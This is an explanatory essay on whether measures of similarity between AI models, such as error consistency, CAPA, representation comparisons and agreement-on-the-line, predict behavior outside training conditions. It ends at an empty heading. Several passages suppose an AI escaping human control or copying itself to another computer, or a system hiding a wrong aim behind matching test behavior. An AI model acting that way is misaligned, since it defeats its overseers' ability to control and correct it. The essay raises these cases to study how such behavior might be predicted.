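# Which measures of similarity between minds predict behavior outside training conditions

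## What a similarity measure has to show

A similarity measure scores how alike two systems are, such as two AI models or a model and a person. It might compare their answers, their patterns of internal activity, the steps by which they reach an answer, their origins, or the goals they pursue. Researchers often use such scores to predict that, because system A resembles system B on familiar kinds of input, A will also act like B on unfamiliar kinds. The score comes only from the familiar inputs, so researchers need some further reason to expect the resemblance to hold on unfamiliar ones.

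People who want AI to be safe need some inference of this form, because they have to judge how a system will behave in situations where nobody could test it beforehand. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls the problem "generalization without room for mistakes". A developer can watch an AI on inputs where misbehavior would do little harm, but can't safely watch what it does with a real chance to escape human control, because failing that test would itself be the disaster. Fewer tests are safe as systems become more capable. An AI that is good enough at hacking, for example, may be dangerous to run at all behind ordinary computer security. Carlsmith doesn't think the problem is hopeless. He is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had the chance. Presumably some of that confidence rests on Bob being a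 human much like other humans. How far it could extend to AIs with alien motives is disputed, and Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* discusses that question.

### Training, representations and readouts

Most current AI models are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose results depend on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. In the simplest case, a program gives the network an example, compares its output with the desired one, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this with more examples. The weights usually start at random values, and the examples arrive in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so two training runs with the same data and design but different seeds end with different weights.

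Developers often train models in stages. BERT, a language model from Google, first learned general patterns from a large body of text. Other researchers then trained it further on narrower data, such as pairs of sentences labeled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. This further training is called fine-tuning, and the model it starts from is called the base model. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) study a hundred versions of BERT that share one base model and differ only in the random seed used for fine-tuning.

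Each layer of a network turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, which is the model's representation of the input at that layer. The standard BERT has twelve layers of 768 artificial neurons, so one layer's representation of a sentence is a list of 768 numbers. A readout is the part of the model that turns a representation into an output. In an image classifier, the readout may be a single last step that computes a weighted sum for each possible label and picks the label with the highest sum.

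A readout can fail even when the representation still holds the information the task requires. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) examines models that turn camera images and verbal instructions into robot movements. Under changed conditions, a readout fitted on familiar data scored worst of all, but one fitted on data from the changed conditions recovered the information. The old readout was no longer aligned with that information. Two models could therefore hold much the same information about an unfamiliar input and still respond to it differently.

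### How inputs become unfamiliar

Inputs are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they differ from it systematically. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines a distribution shift as $P_{train}(X,Y) \neq P_{test}(X,Y)$, where $P$ is the joint probability distribution of inputs $X$ and correct outputs $Y$, so the term covers very different kinds of change.

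A test outside training conditions may change the inputs but keep the task, as when a model trained on photographs has to recognize the same objects in paintings, or it may change the task itself. For example, Ding and colleagues took networks trained to classify small photographs of animals and vehicles and measured how well a newly fitted readout could identify the digits in house numbers from the networks' representations.

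In other cases, the training data contain a clue that is correlated with the right answer but isn't the reason for it, and that correlation doesn't hold outside training. For example, many contradictory sentence pairs contain a negation word, so a model can score well by looking for "not" and then fail when consistent pairs contain it too.

Carlsmith worries most about shifts that give an AI a new opportunity to act. For example, an AI agent might do office work for months on an isolated computer and then receive access that would let it copy itself elsewhere. Its documents and instructions could stay the same.

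Two models can have identical scores in training even if one relies on a correlation that breaks elsewhere. Yu and colleagues describe an artificial data set with a quantity $Y$ to predict and two clues to it. The clue $C$ is a cause of $Y$, which equals $C$ plus noise. The clue $D$ is an effect of $Y$ and equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. Both $C$ and the noise in $Y$ have variance $E^2$, which changes between environments. If $E^2$ is 1/2 in training, a model that predicts $Y$ by $C$ has a mean squared error of 1/2. So does a model that predicts $Y$ by $D/2$, the best use of that clue. In an environment where $E^2$ is 0.01, the first model's error drops to 0.01, while the second's is 0.255, about 25 times as large. Their average training scores gave no sign of this difference, but there was one in their individual predictions, which correlate at only 0.5 even in training.

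### Alike in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought that similarity by itself could explain almost nothing. His *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970) argues that a claim of likeness has no definite meaning until one says in what respect the things are alike. At an airport check-in, a spectator may group the luggage by shape and color, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner and destination, and none of these groupings is wrong.

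Counting shared properties doesn't help. If any collection of things defines a property, that of belonging to the collection, then in a universe of $n$ things every two share exactly $2^{n-2}$ properties, so no pair is more alike than another. With three things, each pair shares two properties, membership in the pair and membership in the trio. We could count only the important properties, but importance depends on who is asking and why. Goodman adds that once we say in what respect two things are similar, the word "similar" becomes superfluous. For example, saying that two bags are similar in that both weigh ten kilos only tells us that both weigh ten kilos.

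This last step seems too dismissive. The psychologist Amos Tversky later built an exact measure of similarity, which adds up the weights of the features two things share and subtracts the weights of the features only one of them has. The context determines the features and their weights. Measures of similarity between AI models depend on the same sort of choices, such as which inputs to use, which layer to examine, and which differences to ignore. But anyone who uses such a score still has to answer Goodman's objection. If two models agree on 98 percent of the test questions, that describes only their answers to those questions, and calling the models similar adds no reason to expect anything about their behavior elsewhere.

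Goodman makes the same argument about prediction in general. Suppose a series of measurements falls on a straight line. The next point would resemble the earlier ones whether it fell on that line or far above it, because either way some curve would run through all the points. The future is bound to resemble the past in some way, so assuming that it will doesn't help us predict where the next point will fall.

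### What agreement leaves open

If two models give the same output on every input in some set, logic alone does not determine whether they will agree outside it. Ten further yes-or-no questions have $2^{10}$, or 1,024, possible patterns of answers, and a model that matches another on a billion earlier questions could produce any of them. One could build a model that produces any chosen pattern by copying the original and adding an exception for each new question whose answer needs to change.

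Comparing models' internal representations narrows the possibilities but doesn't settle whether the models will behave alike. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) shows that models can assign almost the same probabilities to outputs while their representations differ widely. Conversely, *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) acknowledges that models with similar representations are less likely to make dissimilar predictions but still can.

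Saying "less likely" requires a further assumption about either how the systems learn or how they work. An assumption about learning might be that training favors simple rules, so two networks with the same design and data learn the same rule and apply it to new inputs. This sometimes fails, since networks that differ only in their random seed can behave differently on unfamiliar data. An assumption about how the systems work would be that both reach their answers by the same steps and will use those steps on the new inputs. This could be true of every input anyone has examined and still fail if the new situation activates some part of one model that the familiar inputs never used.

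Predicting behavior from similarity also requires an assumption about how the new conditions differ from training. Yu and colleagues point out that no model can generalize to data that bear no resemblance to its training data, and that a model is unlikely to handle even all reasonable shifts at once. Predictions from similarity have the same limits, so a measure that works for blurred photographs may be useless for an agent with new powers.

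### Three things to predict

"A will act like B" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

The easiest aspect of a model's behavior to measure is its average accuracy, the share of new inputs it gets right. Two models with the same accuracy can still give different answers to particular inputs. If each gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, they agree on all 100 when they make the same mistakes, but on only 60 when they have no mistakes in common. A hospital that wants one model to catch another's mistakes needs to know how much their mistakes overlap, which can't be worked out from the two accuracy figures.

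The aim a system pursues is harder to identify. Two trading programs, one meant to raise the client's returns and the other to raise the broker's commissions, could make identical trades in every test if the same trades served both aims. Their behavioral profiles, the records of their outputs, would then be the same. A shared aim also needn't produce matching answers or equal success. A beginner and a grandmaster both play chess to win, but they choose different moves in most positions. The aim often matters most for safety, because a capable system with the wrong aim may do well on every measure of skill.

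### Putting a measure to the test

Whether a particular measure supports a particular prediction has to be tested, and Ding and colleagues propose a general procedure for doing so. Researchers collect many systems that differ in some way, such as their random seeds, and choose one as the reference. For each of the others, they measure how dissimilar it is from the reference and how far its behavior differs from the reference's. They then check whether the two measurements rank the systems in the same order. To test prediction under shift, they measure similarity on familiar inputs and behavior on unfamiliar ones. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022), for example, compares similarity on ordinary test photographs with gaps in accuracy on corrupted ones. For a comparison with humans, a person or a group of people can serve as the reference.

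Rank correlation expresses the match between two orderings as a number from -1 to 1. Here are invented figures for five models.

| Model | Dissimilarity from reference, familiar inputs | Rank | Accuracy gap from reference, new inputs | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.10 | 1 | 2 points | 1 |
| Q | 0.15 | 2 | 9 points | 3 |
| R | 0.22 | 3 | 5 points | 2 |
| S | 0.30 | 4 | 12 points | 4 |
| T | 0.41 | 5 | 20 points | 5 |

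The orderings match except that Q and R change places. Spearman's coefficient starts from the difference $d$ between each model's two ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.9$$

Kendall's coefficient compares how the two lists order each pair of models. Nine of the ten pairs are in the same order on both lists and one isn't, so $\tau = (9-1)/10 = 0.8$. On either coefficient, identical orderings would give 1, reversed orderings -1, and unrelated orderings a value near 0. Five models are too few for much confidence, though. Of the 120 ways to order them, five match this well or better, so a measure that ranked the models at random would do at least this well about 4 percent of the time.

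Ranks are convenient because nobody knows how many points of accuracy a dissimilarity of 0.1 should correspond to, but they ignore the size of the differences. If all the gaps in the table were a hundred times smaller, the correlation would still be 0.9, even though the differences would hardly matter. Ding and colleagues stress that the collection must contain models whose behavior really varies. They usually take the most accurate model as the reference, since a poor one may be far from the good models and even farther from other poor models that make different mistakes. They don't expect correlations close to 1 on any single test, because a measure has to reflect every important difference between two systems, while a test covers only one kind of behavior. They look instead for a measure that does well on many tests.

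A common variant compares every pair of models instead of comparing each model with a reference. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, correlates the similarity of each pair with the gap in their accuracy, and *From Layers to Networks* (2026) still uses that test to assess new measures. A hundred models yield 4,950 pairs, but each model appears in 99 of them, so they provide less evidence than 4,950 independent pairs would.

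All these versions measure behavioral difference as a gap in accuracy, so a high correlation supports only predictions of average accuracy. Two models can have the same accuracy even if they fail on entirely different inputs. A test of predictions about particular answers should instead measure the share of new inputs on which the models disagree. A test of aims also needs situations where the candidate aims call for different actions, such as a trade that would make money for the broker but lose money for the client.

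## Matching behavior on familiar inputs

The simplest way to compare two systems is to give them the same inputs and measure their agreement, which is the share of inputs on which their outputs match. Anyone who can query both systems can do this, even without access to their weights. Agreement alone is weak evidence that two models are alike, because accurate models have to agree often, even if they work in completely different ways.

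### Correcting for chance

Error consistency, or kappa, compares two systems only on whether each is right or wrong on each item, and subtracts the matches expected from their accuracy alone. Robert Geirhos and two colleagues introduced it in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people.

Suppose two models each get 900 of 1,000 items right, and on 900 items they are either both right or both wrong. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the items and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent, so they would match on 82 percent by chance. Kappa divides the excess over chance by the largest excess possible:

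$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

Here $c_{obs}$ is the observed share of matches and $c_{exp}$ is the share expected by chance. The 900 matches are 850 items that both models get right and 50 that both get wrong, so each model shares half of its 100 errors with the other. Unrelated models would share about 10. Kappa would be 1 if the models shared all their errors, 0 if they shared 10, and -0.11 if they shared none.

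### Items that are easy or hard for everyone

The chance calculation treats every item as equally hard, but real test items vary in difficulty. Suppose that on a 1,000-item test, every model gets the same 500 items right and the same 100 wrong, and has an independent 75 percent chance of getting each of the other 400 right. Two such models score 80 percent on average. They match on all 600 fixed items and on about 250 of the rest, which makes 85 percent, while the chance formula predicts 68 percent. Kappa is therefore 0.53, even though the two models match no more often than chance on the 400 items where they can differ.

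Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or Impossible*, found this pattern in ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. They trained variants of one image classifier, changing its architecture, training method, random seed or the order of its data. Kappa with the original was about 0.7 whatever they changed. Changing the architecture made no more difference than unpredictable rounding by the graphics chips. They then compared eleven very different classifiers. At least ten of them were right on 46.0 percent of the images, and at least ten were wrong on another 11.5 percent. When the researchers removed such images, kappa fell sharply, often to nearly zero.

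Part of that fall comes from the selection itself. With only two models, removing every item on which they match would leave only mismatches. Meding and colleagues correctly point out that any two of their models could still have agreed on the remaining images, but the removal discards mostly matches. The low scores therefore probably understate the models' similarity, which the high scores overstate.

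Whether a network classifies an image correctly seems to depend largely on the image. People who had to pick which of two images would be easier for a network were right 81 percent of the time. If model A fails on an image, model B will probably fail on it too, but that prediction would be almost as accurate for any other classifier. A high kappa between A and B is informative about B in particular only if it is higher than A's kappa with other models. The same caution applies to unfamiliar inputs. Geirhos and colleagues found kappas of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.67 between image networks on three sets of altered images. The networks' errors therefore remain somewhat similar under these shifts, but the altered sets may also contain many images that are easy or hard for all models.

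### Are language models making the same mistakes?

On multiple-choice questions, kappa has a further defect. Two models that both answer wrongly count as matching even if they choose different wrong answers. Kappa also ignores how confident the models were. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a replacement called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. It has the same form as kappa but defines both ingredients differently. Observed agreement is the probability that two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over the questions:

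$$c_{obs} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{questions}}\ \sum_{\text{options } o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

If one model leans 51 to 49 toward the first of two options and another leans 51 to 49 toward the second, this counts as about half a match, whereas simple agreement would count it as none. For questions with $k$ options each, chance agreement is

$$c_{exp} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1}$$

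where $\bar p$ is the average probability that a model gives to the correct option. In the earlier example of two models with 90 percent accuracy, suppose that the questions have four options and that both models are always certain. If they choose the same wrong option on all 50 of their common errors, CAPA is 0.46. If they always choose different ones, it is 0.20. Kappa is 0.44 either way.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 language models that were public by early 2025, using two collections of hard questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. CAPA treats all questions as equally hard for a given model, so this result might arise because models find the same questions hard. But similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they conclude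 that difficulty isn't the main explanation.

CAPA also predicted some behavior in a different task. Nine models judged 39 models' free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher marks to models that had resembled them on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, since more accurate models deserve higher marks and also resemble good judges more. With accuracy held constant, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. The judging task used the same questions in a different format, so its conditions differed only modestly from those of the original comparison.

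Free-text answers have also become more alike. In *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) gave the same 10,000 prompts from public benchmarks to 32 models released up to early 2026. The models came from six families, including GPT, Claude and Qwen. Another model turned each response into a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning, and the distance between two models was the average distance between their responses to the same prompt. For 21 of the 32 models, the nearest neighbor came from the same family. Later models were closer to other families than earlier ones, with a correlation of -0.52 between distance and release date. Three other ways of encoding the responses gave nearly the same result. Qiao and colleagues didn't test whether models that answered these prompts similarly also give similar answers to unfamiliar ones.

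### One hundred versions of BERT

The best-known test of whether a match on familiar inputs extends to unfamiliar ones was run in 2019 on BERT, a tiny model by current standards. The task was again to decide whether one sentence implies another, and the training data came from the MNLI dataset.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) identified a shortcut that works well on MNLI. A model can answer that the first sentence implies the second whenever the first contains every word of the second. This gives the right answer for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge", but it wrongly gives the same answer if the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge". A model that works out who paid whom would get both pairs right.

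The training data hardly distinguish these two strategies. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs where the word-overlap shortcut gives the right answer and only 261 where it doesn't. Of those exceptions, 133 have a negation in the first sentence but not in the second, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these by also learning that a dropped "not" means a contradiction. That leaves 128 pairs, about 5 percent of those with complete overlap, as evidence against the word-overlap shortcut. The ordinary MNLI test comes from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't distinguish the strategies well either.

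The researchers therefore built HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates, on which guessing would score 50 percent. Word overlap or a narrower version of the same shortcut leads to the right answer in half of the pairs and the wrong answer in the other half.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same BERT base model on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random seed. On the familiar test, all 100 runs scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and two runs gave the same answer on an average of 93.1 percent of the sentence pairs. Models that give the same answer are either both right or both wrong, so the average kappa must have been at least about 0.74. Much of this agreement came from easy and hard items, since all 100 runs were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 sentence pairs and all were wrong on another 526.

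On HANS, the runs still behaved alike in five of the six main categories. They did well in all three where the shortcuts give the right answer, and badly in two of the three where they don't. Their results differed in the remaining category, where the second sentence rearranges or picks out words from the first but doesn't follow from it. The table gives the results for that category's five sentence types.

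| Type | First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
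| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

On the swapped sentences, which require only telling the subject from the object, accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 percent. The runs seem to have relied on the shortcut to different degrees, since even the best was not far above guessing and so hadn't simply learned the correct rule.

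This is strong evidence that two models can match closely on familiar inputs and still diverge on particular unfamiliar ones. It is weaker evidence about whether similarity scores can rank models, because all the runs were about equally alike on the familiar test, so there was little variation in similarity to compare with their differences on HANS. Ding and colleagues used the same hundred models to test measures of representation, and other researchers have tried blending the models' weights. Later sections cover both.

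### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for the same problem in other kinds of model. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on new data from the training source. Such a procedure does not select for models that also do well on data from other sources, and arbitrary details such as the random seed determine which model it returns.

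They contrast this with cases where the training data favor the wrong rule. Photographs of skin lesions, for example, may show ink that a doctor drew around the suspicious ones. The ink helps a model identify cancer in familiar photographs, so every well-trained model should learn to use it, and all of them should fail when it is missing. One run's behavior would then predict another's well, even if both were bad at the task. The BERT runs show both patterns, since they failed together on passives but differed on swapped subjects and objects.

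D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet that differed only in their seeds. They then tested them on ObjectNet, which shows familiar kinds of objects in unusual positions and settings. Two runs disagreed on 16 percent of the ordinary test images on average, but on 51 percent of the ObjectNet images. Some of the difference comes from the choice of objects, because on ordinary photographs of the kinds that ObjectNet includes, they disagreed on 24.5 percent. Yet their average accuracy on ObjectNet hardly varied. It was 25.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Anyone who used one run to predict another's accuracy would have been almost exactly right, while the same method would have failed for half of the individual answers. (The next section discusses forecasts of average accuracy.)

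Accuracy also varied more between runs on heavily pixelated images than on ordinary ones, with standard deviations of 2.4 and 0.1 points. Two classifiers of retinal photographs had nearly identical patterns of confidence on images from the four types of camera used in training, but different patterns on images from a fifth.

D'Amour and colleagues trained a larger version of the language model BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times on MNLI. The resulting 100 models scored between 83.4 and 84.4 percent on the familiar test. The rank correlation between that score and accuracy on HANS was 0.07 (95 percent confidence interval -0.14 to 0.27), compared with 0.40 and 0.43 for tests with spelling errors. A model's rank on one kind of unfamiliar test was also a poor predictor of its rank on most others, so a good result on spelling errors is weak evidence that a model can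 handle swapped subjects and objects.

### How much of the variation is noise

When 100 models score within one point of each other on a test, their ranking may be mostly luck, in which case it can't predict much. Jordan (2023) argues in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* that this is normal on familiar data. He trained the same classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. On the 10,000 test images, the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points. He then split the test images in half. The runs that scored in the top quarter on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points.

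His explanation is that the runs make nearly independent errors. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that get image $i$ wrong. If an error on one image makes a run neither more nor less likely to err on another, its accuracy on $n$ images has variance

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the actual one was 0.149. Only the excess reflects real differences in quality between runs. Because variances add, those differences have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.149^2 - 0.145^2} \approx 0.03$ points. On an unlimited supply of similar photographs, nearly all the runs would have almost the same accuracy.

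The argument holds less well on shifted data. Jordan also trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet and estimated the spread in their accuracy with the noise removed. It was 0.034 points on ordinary test images, 0.179 on ObjectNet and 0.257 on a set of sketches. Jordan says it is unknown why shifted data bring out real differences. The differences are still small, and it takes about 50 runs to find a pair whose accuracy on sketches differs by more than one point.

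On HANS, accuracy differs between runs by far more than noise can explain. Each type of sentence has 1,000 examples, so independent errors could produce a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points. For sentences with swapped subjects and objects, the standard deviation was 17 points. HANS differs from the photographs in that its designers chose examples to separate two strategies that work almost equally well on the training data. If a shift doesn't separate the available strategies, accuracy may barely vary between runs.

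Jordan's argument also applies only to average accuracy. Two of his longer CIFAR-10 runs with different seeds classified 5.19 percent of the test images differently. When he used the same seed for two runs but changed a single starting weight in one of them by 0.1 percent, they still differed on 5.14 percent of the images.

### Larger and newer language models

Few researchers can afford to train a large language model many times, and *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across seeds are rare even for fine-tuning. The available results suggest that averages are fairly stable, while narrower measurements vary more. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports highly consistent training across seeds, apart from some outliers, in 50 training runs of models with 14 million to 410 million weights. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*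 (2026) trained models with 3 billion weights from three seeds and found average scores between 54.0 and 54.5 on a range of tasks. But an extra stage of training on artificial data lowered the score on a grammar test by 0.3 points with one seed and raised it by 0.9 with another.

Model size itself may increase agreement. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tracked how much models trained with different seeds differed in the probabilities they gave to the next word. The models converged at first, then diverged. All but the smaller ones then slowly converged again, and larger models did so faster. Agreement was worse on rare words than on common ones, so models that agree closely overall may still differ on unusual inputs.

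Safety behavior can also depend on the seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports results from fine-tuning each model five times on the same data. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with about a billion weights scored 0.73 for harmfulness with one seed and 0.82 with another.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, test what happens when one model becomes more like another. They trained 278 small language models, identical except for their seeds, on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned each model on a new task, computing the angle between two lines that connect cities. The cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the unfamiliar test mixed the two groups. The models'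 errors at the end of the original training were within 5 percent of each other, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7 to 50 percent.

Next, Yang and Park trained two of the poor models to imitate the outputs of one of the best on ordinary training text. This raised how often the poor models' top prediction matched the good model's from 81 percent to 83 or 84 percent. After fine-tuning, the imitators' accuracy on the mixed questions was still about 7 percent. When Yang and Park instead trained the poor models to reproduce the good model's internal representations, and continued this training during fine-tuning, accuracy rose to 27 or 28 percent. Matching outputs more closely didn't help here, but agreement rose by only two or three points, and Yang and Park didn't test a near-perfect imitation.

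### When training guarantees a match

Under some conditions, two models trained separately must behave alike, and Qiao and colleagues prove a theorem about what those conditions are. Suppose that model A learns to imitate a target, $p_A$, which gives the probability of each possible response to a prompt in A's training data. The trained model gives its own probabilities, $q_A$. Model B has a target $p_B$ and probabilities $q_B$. The theorem measures the gap between two sets of probabilities by their total variation, TV, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one group of responses. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no responses in common. Averaged over the prompts that the models meet in use,

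$$\text{TV}(q_A, q_B) \le \eta + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_A \varepsilon_A}{2}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_B \varepsilon_B}{2}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the average TV between the two targets on those prompts, and $\varepsilon$ is a model's learning error, the average amount by which it falls short of its target on training prompts. $\kappa$ measures how well training covered the prompts in use and is unrelated to error consistency.

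The proof bounds the gap between A and B on each prompt by the sum of three gaps: between A and its target, between the two targets, and between B and its target. The average gap between the targets is $\eta$. For the other two gaps, Pinsker's inequality limits the TV on each prompt to $\sqrt{K/2}$, where $K$ is the model's learning error on that prompt. An average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, so it is enough to limit the average of $K$ over the prompts in use.

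Training limits that average only over training prompts, and this is why the theorem needs a coverage condition. The condition requires that no prompt be more than $\kappa$ times as common in use as it was in training. If $P(x)$ is how often prompt $x$ occurs in training and $\xi(x)$ how often it occurs in use, then $\xi(x) \le \kappa P(x)$, and so

$$\sum_x \xi(x)K(x) \le \kappa \sum_x P(x)K(x) = \kappa\varepsilon$$

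Suppose two models have identical targets and a learning error of 0.0002 each. If the prompts in use are distributed exactly as in training, $\kappa$ is 1 and the average gap is at most 0.02. If some kind of prompt makes up one in a thousand training prompts but one in ten in use, $\kappa$ is 100 and the limit rises to 0.2. At a $\kappa$ of 2,500, the limit is 1, which holds for any two models anyway. If prompts in use include some that could never have occurred in training, no finite $\kappa$ exists and the theorem doesn't limit the gap, though the models may still match on those prompts.

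Even with perfect coverage, the guarantee is weak for long responses, because the learning error adds up from word to word. A model with an error of 0.01 per word has a total error of 1 on a 100-word response. By the formula, two such models could differ by as much as $2\sqrt{1/2}$, or 1.4, which again rules out nothing. The theorem also applies most directly to models that learn only by predicting text. Applying it to a model with further training on human preferences requires assuming that the model is close to some effective target. Qiao and colleagues couldn't measure any of these quantities for the 32 models on their map, so they don't offer the theorem as the reason the families are converging.

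It does help explain why close agreement on MNLI guaranteed so little about behavior on HANS. Pairs that contradict the word-overlap shortcut were rare in training but make up a large part of HANS, so $\kappa$ is large at best. The training data may contain nothing comparable to an AI agent's first real opportunity to copy itself to another computer.

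## Forecasting average accuracy from agreement between models

In many new settings, a developer can forecast a model's accuracy to within a few percentage points by counting how often two models give the same answer. The developer needs inputs from the new setting, but not labels giving the right answers. The method relies on two empirical patterns that researchers found by testing hundreds of models.

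### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared each model's accuracy on familiar data with its accuracy on shifted data. One test used the small photographs of CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10.2, a later collection assembled in nearly the same way, as the shifted data. When the researchers plotted one accuracy against the other, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line, a pattern known as accuracy-on-the-line.

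A straight line through raw percentages would eventually pass 100, so the researchers first converted each accuracy with the probit transform, $\Phi^{-1}$. $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point $z$ standard deviations above its mean, and the probit reverses this, turning a share back into $z$. An accuracy of 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1, and 98 percent becomes about 2. A rise from 98 to 99 percent therefore counts for about eleven times as much as a rise from 50 to 51. With slope $a$ and intercept $b$, the line is

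$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{new}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{familiar}) + b$$

The fit was close. $R^2$, the share of the variation that a line accounts for, was 0.997 for CIFAR-10.2, 0.996 for a recollected version of ImageNet, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Simple methods such as logistic regression fell on the same line as neural networks. Training a network for longer or on more data moved it along the line.

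One proposed explanation, by Horia Mania and Suvrit Sra, is that a weaker model rarely gets an input right when a stronger one gets it wrong. This fits the earlier finding that the same images tend to be easy or hard for every network.

The pattern doesn't hold for every shift. Camelyon17 tests whether models can detect tumors in tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Among models with 95 percent accuracy on familiar images, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing, to 95 percent.

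### Fitting the line without labels

Anyone who could fit this line directly would already have labels for the new data and could simply measure accuracy. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way around this. When the accuracies of neural networks lie on a line, the agreement between pairs of networks usually lies on a line too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. When the accuracies don't lie on a line, agreement usually doesn't either. The simpler version of their method, ALine-S, has five steps:

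1. Collect several models trained for the same task, and measure each one's accuracy on labeled familiar data.
2. For every pair of models, measure agreement on the familiar data and on the unlabeled new data.
3. Apply the probit transform to the agreement figures and fit a line to them.
4. Check that the points really lie close to the line. Baek and colleagues count an $R^2$ of at least 0.95 as strong. If the fit is weak, the forecast is unreliable.
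5. Insert each model's familiar accuracy into the equation of the line, and convert the result back into a percentage.

In an example with invented figures, three models agree pairwise on 88, 90 and 93 percent of familiar inputs, and on 77.0, 79.5 and 83.7 percent of new ones. After the probit transform, these points lie on a line with slope 0.8 and intercept -0.2. One of the models has 92 percent accuracy on familiar data, which is a probit of 1.405. The line gives 0.8 × 1.405 - 0.2 = 0.924, and $\Phi(0.924)$ is 0.82, so its forecast accuracy on the new data is about 82 percent.

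A second version, ALine-D, also uses the particular agreement between a model and each of the others. For each pair, it starts with their agreement on new data and adds the gap between accuracy and agreement on familiar data, scaled by the slope:

$$\overline{\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{new})} = \Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_{new}) + a\left(\overline{\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{familiar})} - \Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_{familiar})\right)$$

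The bars mark averages over the two models. Suppose two models are each 92 percent accurate on familiar inputs, and they agree on 90 percent of those inputs but only 78 percent of new ones, which puts them slightly below the line. The equation then estimates their accuracy on new inputs at about 81 percent, instead of the 82 percent it would give if they were on the line. Each pair of models gives one such equation, so three or more models give enough equations to solve for each model's accuracy.

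Nobody has fully explained why the accuracy and agreement lines match for neural networks. A model's agreement with a perfect model would equal its accuracy, but Baek and colleagues found that the lines matched even for pairs of poor models. The lines often didn't match for other kinds of model. On foggy versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs, random forests and several other older methods lay on the same accuracy line as neural networks, but their agreement followed different lines.

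### Accuracy of the forecasts

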